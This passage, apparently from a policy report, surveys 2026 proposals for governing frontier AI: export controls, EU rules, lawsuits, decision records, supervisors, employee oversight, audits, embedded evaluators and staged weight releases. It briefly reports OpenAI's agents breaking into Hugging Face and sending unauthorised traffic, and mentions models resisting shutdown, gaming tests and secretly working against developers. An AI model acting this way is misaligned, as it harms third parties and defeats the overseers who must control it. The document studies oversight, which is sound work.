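Export controls let a government require a licence before a technology goes abroad. They work fairly well on chips, which are physical objects with a buyer and an address, and they were too effective on Fable 5, because Anthropic could switch it off. They do little to restrict published weights, which people in many countries already have. They are also unsuited to Kimi or Qwen, since those models come into the United States from China rather than leaving it.

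Export controls could stop American developers from publishing weights, but Just Security argues that this would push other countries towards Chinese models without slowing China down. Governments, universities and start-ups that can't build their own will adapt whichever open model they can get.

The US government has threatened the Chinese developers directly. In July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" over distillation. American companies need a licence to supply a business on that list. Listing Moonshot could make it harder to get American technology for its next model, but would not remove K3 from computers that already have it. By late November officials had taken no such action against Chinese AI companies.

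A ban on using dangerous open models would have more effect than its critics think. MacCarthy points out that most people download weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A ban would push such models onto obscure sites that ordinary businesses avoid. It would do much less to stop a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group with its own servers, which is why MacCarthy also wants an agreement with China.

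A ban would hinder defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the break-in by OpenAI's agents, and did in hours what would usually take days.

In November officials were discussing a milder measure, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). American companies that use Chinese models would have to say so on their websites. Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, would be one of them. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support inside the administration or would become a formal rule.

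Disclosure would cost little and tell customers something they might want to know. But it would sort models by nationality, which is a crude guide to danger. Airbnb would have to disclose its Chinese models, even though it says it runs them only through approved American providers that keep its data separate, while a company using an American open model without safeguards would have nothing to disclose. Use of Chinese models is also widespread. The three most used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese, and Reuters found an Alibaba model on a US government website.

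Uren cites reports that the Chinese government is considering export limits on new open-weight models, and he doubts that it will stay comfortable with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove. If it imposes limits, American companies that depend on those models would be subject to a decision by a government they have no vote in.

### Europe's rules for open models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy on copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its design and use.

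The exemption does not apply to models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

Kimi K3 is almost certainly over that threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per token for each parameter in use. K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would reach 10²⁵ calculations after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. K3 would probably not qualify as open source anyway, because its licence restricts larger businesses that resell it.

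Europe therefore regulates modest open models more lightly than the strongest ones, while the American framework of August left out all open models, however strong. The European duties are also compulsory, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do most of the testing themselves and don't need a licence before release. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which would stop official downloads but wouldn't remove existing copies.

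### The November lawsuits

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Voters elect California's attorney general, so the suit is also an attempt by an elected government to control a developer, though only after the attack.

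Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They are using California's laws against unfair business practices to try to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). As evidence, they cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

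California has the easier case because a court can examine one attack and ask what OpenAI should have done to prevent it. The nonprofits want a judge to halt much of an industry over harms that mostly haven't happened, under a general law on business conduct. Nobody voted for the plaintiffs, and a ruling in their favor would rest on a law that legislators did not write with frontier AI in mind. A court order would also leave Moonshot and other developers outside the case free to continue.

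## Proposals for dividing authority among leaders, employees and outsiders

Many reformers would let companies keep building models but give someone else, such as a staff representative or an outside inspector, a share in the largest decisions. This is less drastic than having a judge halt frontier development, which would take the decision away from the companies altogether. That share varies a lot. An inspector who may read everything but can only write a report has much less power than one who can delay a launch for a week.

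### An owner, a supervisor and two clocks

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) tries to work out in detail how to divide authority. It argues that people have control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action in time to change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to do so. A right to warn or to publish a report isn't enough. If a decision is irreversible, someone has to be able to stop it beforehand.

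Dividing authority among leaders, employees and outsiders is a form of institutional control, and it depends on technical control, which is the ability to monitor a model or shut it down. An off switch is little use if nobody has the authority and time to press it, or if the model can resist.

The researchers want anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

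1. Which people inside the organisation can stop a decision, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders check the decision, and what power do they have if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI builds AI too fast for anyone to check?

A proper answer includes a person's name, a starting date, a number outsiders can measure, and a stopping mechanism that somebody has used or tested. A company that has never stopped anything can say so.

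Under one proposal, a company would write a record of each decision before it releases a model, scales up its training or lets agents run. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still undo the decision. If the person responsible for the decision overrode a warning, the public summary would name that person. The objectors' names would go only to an outside supervisor, so that junior staff could speak safely.

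After a serious failure, reviewers would check whether the owner had disclosed the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing. They would not punish a reasonable decision that turned out badly, because owners might then avoid difficult decisions, as a surgeon might keep death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. The arrangement could still fail if the company named an owner too junior to have influence, or recorded objections only after it had decided.

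The supervisor would work inside the company with an employee's access, but a fund shared by the participating companies would pay their salary. Concerns would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone who did not report to the chief executive could stop a training run above a set amount of computing power, the release of a model above a set capability, or the use of agents outside a closed test environment.

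Rosenbacke and colleagues model this on bank supervision and acknowledge how it can fail. Switzerland's regulator had broad powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed in 2023. An AI supervisor could be just as timid. It would also depend on the company for information, and on experts who had worked for AI companies or hoped to.

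The clocks would measure how long a company took to build each model and how long an independent team took to check it. A separate independent body would define the review before it started, so that nobody could shorten it later. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and one team needs six months to check each. The first review ends six months after its model is ready. The fourth review ends twelve months after its model is ready, when the company finishes its seventh model.

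Rosenbacke and colleagues use "review debt" to mean unresolved findings that pass from one model to the next. They want companies to state in advance which checks they must finish before taking the next step. A company could game this by starting the building clock late or listing very few checks. A long review can also be a bad one, so the clocks don't directly measure safety. But they would reveal delays like OpenAI's in 2026, when engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from agents in May but did not understand its importance until an audit in July.

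### Fifty older mechanisms, and what publication would change

The researchers collected fifty older examples, from football referees to the annual public test of Britain's coins, to show that none of this is new. They tagged each example by the question it illustrates. Fourteen concern who inside an organisation can say no, thirteen concern outside checks, ten concern time, eight illustrate the whole argument, and five show why answers should be public.

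They report that almost every mechanism began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Their table doesn't record how each one began, though, and some entries fit this account poorly. The 1987 treaty that let American and Soviet inspectors onto each other's missile sites needed both governments' agreement. American carmakers recall faulty cars under a 1966 law. One entry is a failure in which the regulator let Boeing check much of its own 737 MAX, and two crashes later killed 346 people.

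The researchers chose the examples to illustrate their principles and say the list is not evidence that any of them would work for AI. The list does show that people in many fields have separated the person who acts from the person who checks, but not how often this prevented a disaster. Three of the four researchers also work on tools for reviewing decisions, which they disclose.

For now they ask companies only to publish who holds each power, a summary of their decisions, and the two times. A company could start doing this next week without its rivals' agreement. The supervisor's stop would need a contract, which would take effect once enough companies had signed, and they think lasting oversight would need a law.

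Publishing decision records would mainly make specific people accountable for decisions. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, press reports did not name the person or group responsible, and a decision record would have. Publication can also improve a company's reasoning if someone competent reads what it publishes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models might automate research, and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, because of other evidence, that the risk was very low, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version, though the model in question, Claude Opus 4.6, had already been released.

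Publication does much less to change a company's incentives. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that hospitals, banks and investors will favour developers who give good answers, but concede that if they don't, the first company to publish will pay for governance and get nothing in return. In California, a promise would be more binding if a large developer put it in its safety framework, because the state can fine the developer for breaking it. Companies know this, and may prefer to publish their promises in other documents.

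### Works councils, board seats and the right to refuse

Employees could get a formal share in decisions in several ways. The Brookings commentary mentions works councils and an elected director, and DeepMind's organisers want a right of moral refusal. Other industries have used similar arrangements for decades, though mostly for matters other than product safety.

A works council is a body of elected staff whom managers must inform and consult. German employees can set one up in a workplace with as few as five permanent staff. Managers need the council's agreement on some matters, such as technology that monitors employees, but owners still decide what the company makes. A council at an AI company would therefore be consulted on model releases only if the company added them to the list of subjects that require consultation, and managers could still decide before consulting it.

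Board seats give employees a vote. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, staff representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the executives. Shareholders can normally win a tied vote because the chair has a second vote. Under this rule, OpenAI's staff of about 4,500 would choose half of its board.

Germany also provides unusually good evidence on whether such boards paralyse a company. A 1994 reform ended the requirement that new stock corporations give employees a third of their board seats, but kept it for existing ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. They found no effect on wages, and if anything the companies with employee directors invested more.

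That is reassuring about the business but is weak evidence about safety. At Volkswagen, staff representatives held half the board seats while the company was selling diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Directors can't object to something nobody has told the board. Employee directors may also want what other employees want, which is often growth and secure jobs. If OpenAI's staff had elected directors in 2023, those directors would probably have voted to keep Altman.

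A right to refuse lets one employee act without majority support. In its weaker form, the employee can decline a task, but the company can give the work to someone else. The stronger form, a stop-work rule, halts the task for everyone. At Toyota, any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord, and the production line stops if the team can't fix the problem in time. Operators of American offshore oil platforms must let any worker stop a task that poses an imminent danger, without fear of punishment.

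Employees who have the right to stop work don't always use it. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had that authority before the rig exploded in 2010. Federal investigators listed the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings among the contributing causes.

Letting any safety employee stop a release could block most safe releases. If each of 100 safety staff has this power and an independent 1% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model, there is a 63% chance that at least one will object. Requiring five objectors reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 0.3%. That figure would be higher in practice, because colleagues share evidence and persuade each other, so their mistakes are not independent. A company could limit the harm from false alarms by letting a small group impose a short delay and requiring someone senior to end or extend it.

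An AI company would also have to adapt the trigger. A worker on an oil platform can often see or smell the danger, but an AI researcher may have only a worrying test result about harm that could happen months later on somebody else's computer. A rule limited to imminent danger would therefore rarely apply.

### What auditors could establish

Employees depend on the company for their pay and often own its shares, a conflict of interest that outside auditors are meant to be free of. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors use confidential information to check companies' claims about safety and security, and compare those companies' practices with recognised standards. An audit would cover the whole company, including how its staff use unreleased models.

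Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance that an audit can provide, and they want the most advanced developers to reach the second soon. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more access and a wider look at the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any important deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

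An audit can also fail because of who pays for it. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars. Andersen approved Enron's accounts, and both firms collapsed. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could remove a bad auditor's accreditation. Audit findings should expire when their assumptions no longer hold, because a change to a model can make a conclusion misleading within days.

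Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is getting ahead of the science. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but AI companies don't make standard claims about the risk of losing control of a model, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. A company may even have trained its model to do well on the tests. Cotra's objection is a good reason to publish the evidence along with an auditor's verdict. It also weakens the case for letting an auditor forbid a release on judgment alone, although the company's judgment depends on the same undeveloped science.

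### What companies have delivered since September

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators work inside the company and can examine a model during training.

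Amodei promised this kind of access on 12 September 2026, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have the same access as senior staff doing comparable work, control over what they write, a direct line to the board, and funding that would continue after an unwelcome finding. They did not ask for the power to block a release, and they accepted that companies could redact material for reasons such as security and privacy, as long as the redaction process had a time limit.

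On 29 September, Donald Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord created no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

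Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators in on different terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Evaluators | METR; also SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Employee-like access for six METR staff | Selected resources for each assessment |
| Publication | METR publishes its conclusions; Anthropic can redact sensitive material | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
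| Announced power to block a release | None | None |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can still require some redactions.

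METR had started work at Anthropic a month before Amodei's promise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people that spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. It was independent enough to disagree publicly with Anthropic about the company's warning threshold, but readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust because of the redactions.

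OpenAI's terms are narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the access falls short of what Altman promised. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether anyone would notice. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms could matter a great deal because staff often know about problems that are never written down.

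METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities for that work. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

Neither company has announced that any evaluator has the power to stop a release. At most, an evaluator can publish its disagreement or persuade someone who does have that power, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

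Amodei would leave it to governments to block dangerous models. Under the framework his company proposed in June 2026, independent evaluators would publish reviews, and a government could block or deter the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. A government has more legitimacy than a nonprofit to stop a lawful business, but it would need enough experts to understand the evaluators' reviews.

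### Publishing a model in stages

Evaluators would be most useful before a company publishes a model's weights, since that is the only kind of release it can't take back. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only as far as they can show is safe, rather than simply choosing between open and closed. Government AI safety institutes would help write the standards. A small model might need few checks. The ten most downloaded open-weight text models in mid-2025 varied in size by a factor of about 400, so one rule for all of them would make little sense.

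A developer might begin by offering a model only as a service. It could then give vetted researchers deeper access, perhaps letting them retrain the model on computers the developer controls. Later, it could publish the weights if the model passed agreed tests with its safeguards removed. Outsiders would gain more power at each stage, and the developer could turn back at any point before publishing the weights.

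Giving researchers their own copies of a model is riskier than letting them work on the developer's computers. In February 2023 Meta supplied the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Vetting researchers also gives the developer power over its critics, because the developer can favour people who are unlikely to embarrass it. An independent panel could choose the researchers instead.

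A delay gives defenders time to repair software, but only until someone else publishes an equally capable model. If a developer waits six months and a rival publishes after two, defenders get about two months. A test's usefulness depends on its pass mark, which each company now sets for itself. A shared standard would help if developers in other countries also followed it.

### A release that half the safety team opposes

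Suppose a company with 100 safety staff wants to publish the weights of a model stronger than any open one. Fifty of the staff object because the model can carry out serious cyberattacks once its safeguards are removed. The other fifty reply that a rival will probably publish an equally strong model in three months, and that small companies and hospitals need good tools for defence now.

| Arrangement | Who would know of the dispute | Who could delay publication | Who would answer for the result |
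|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | Leaders and safety staff | The chief executive or the board | The company, if someone sues and wins |
| Published decision record | The public, in outline | Nobody new | The named owner |
| Supervisor with a stop | The supervisor, in full | The supervisor, if the model is above the agreed threshold | The owner, and the supervisor for using or not using the stop |
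| Works council | Elected staff | The council, while consultation lasts | Management |
| Elected directors | The board, if someone tells it | A majority of the board | The board |
| Individual right to refuse | The refusers' managers | The refusers, if nobody can replace them | Management |
| Stop-work rule | Everyone working on the release | Enough objectors, for a fixed period | Whoever overrules them |
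| Embedded evaluator | The evaluator, and perhaps later the public | Nobody new | The company's leaders |
| Release in stages | Testers and vetted partners | Whoever judges the tests | The company, and whoever set the pass mark |

The company could combine several of these proposals. The objectors might stop the release for two weeks while an embedded evaluator repeated the disputed test and reported directly to the board. A chief executive who still wanted to publish would sign as the owner of the decision and answer the objections in writing. The company could then give the model to vetted defenders for two months before publishing the weights.

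All this would take about ten weeks, and the rival is likely to publish in three months. Defenders would therefore get most of the benefit that the company could give them by delaying. The company would lose some publicity and perhaps some customers.

If the model was safe, delaying it would also do harm. Small companies and hospitals would have waited ten weeks for no reason, and they would probably never know whom to blame. The record should therefore include the reasons for a delay as well as for a release.

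After these steps, the chief executive could still publish unless the supervisor used its power to stop publication. Even then, the company might leave the contract or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect a contract to bind only willing companies, and think restraining an unwilling one would require a law with licences and penalties.
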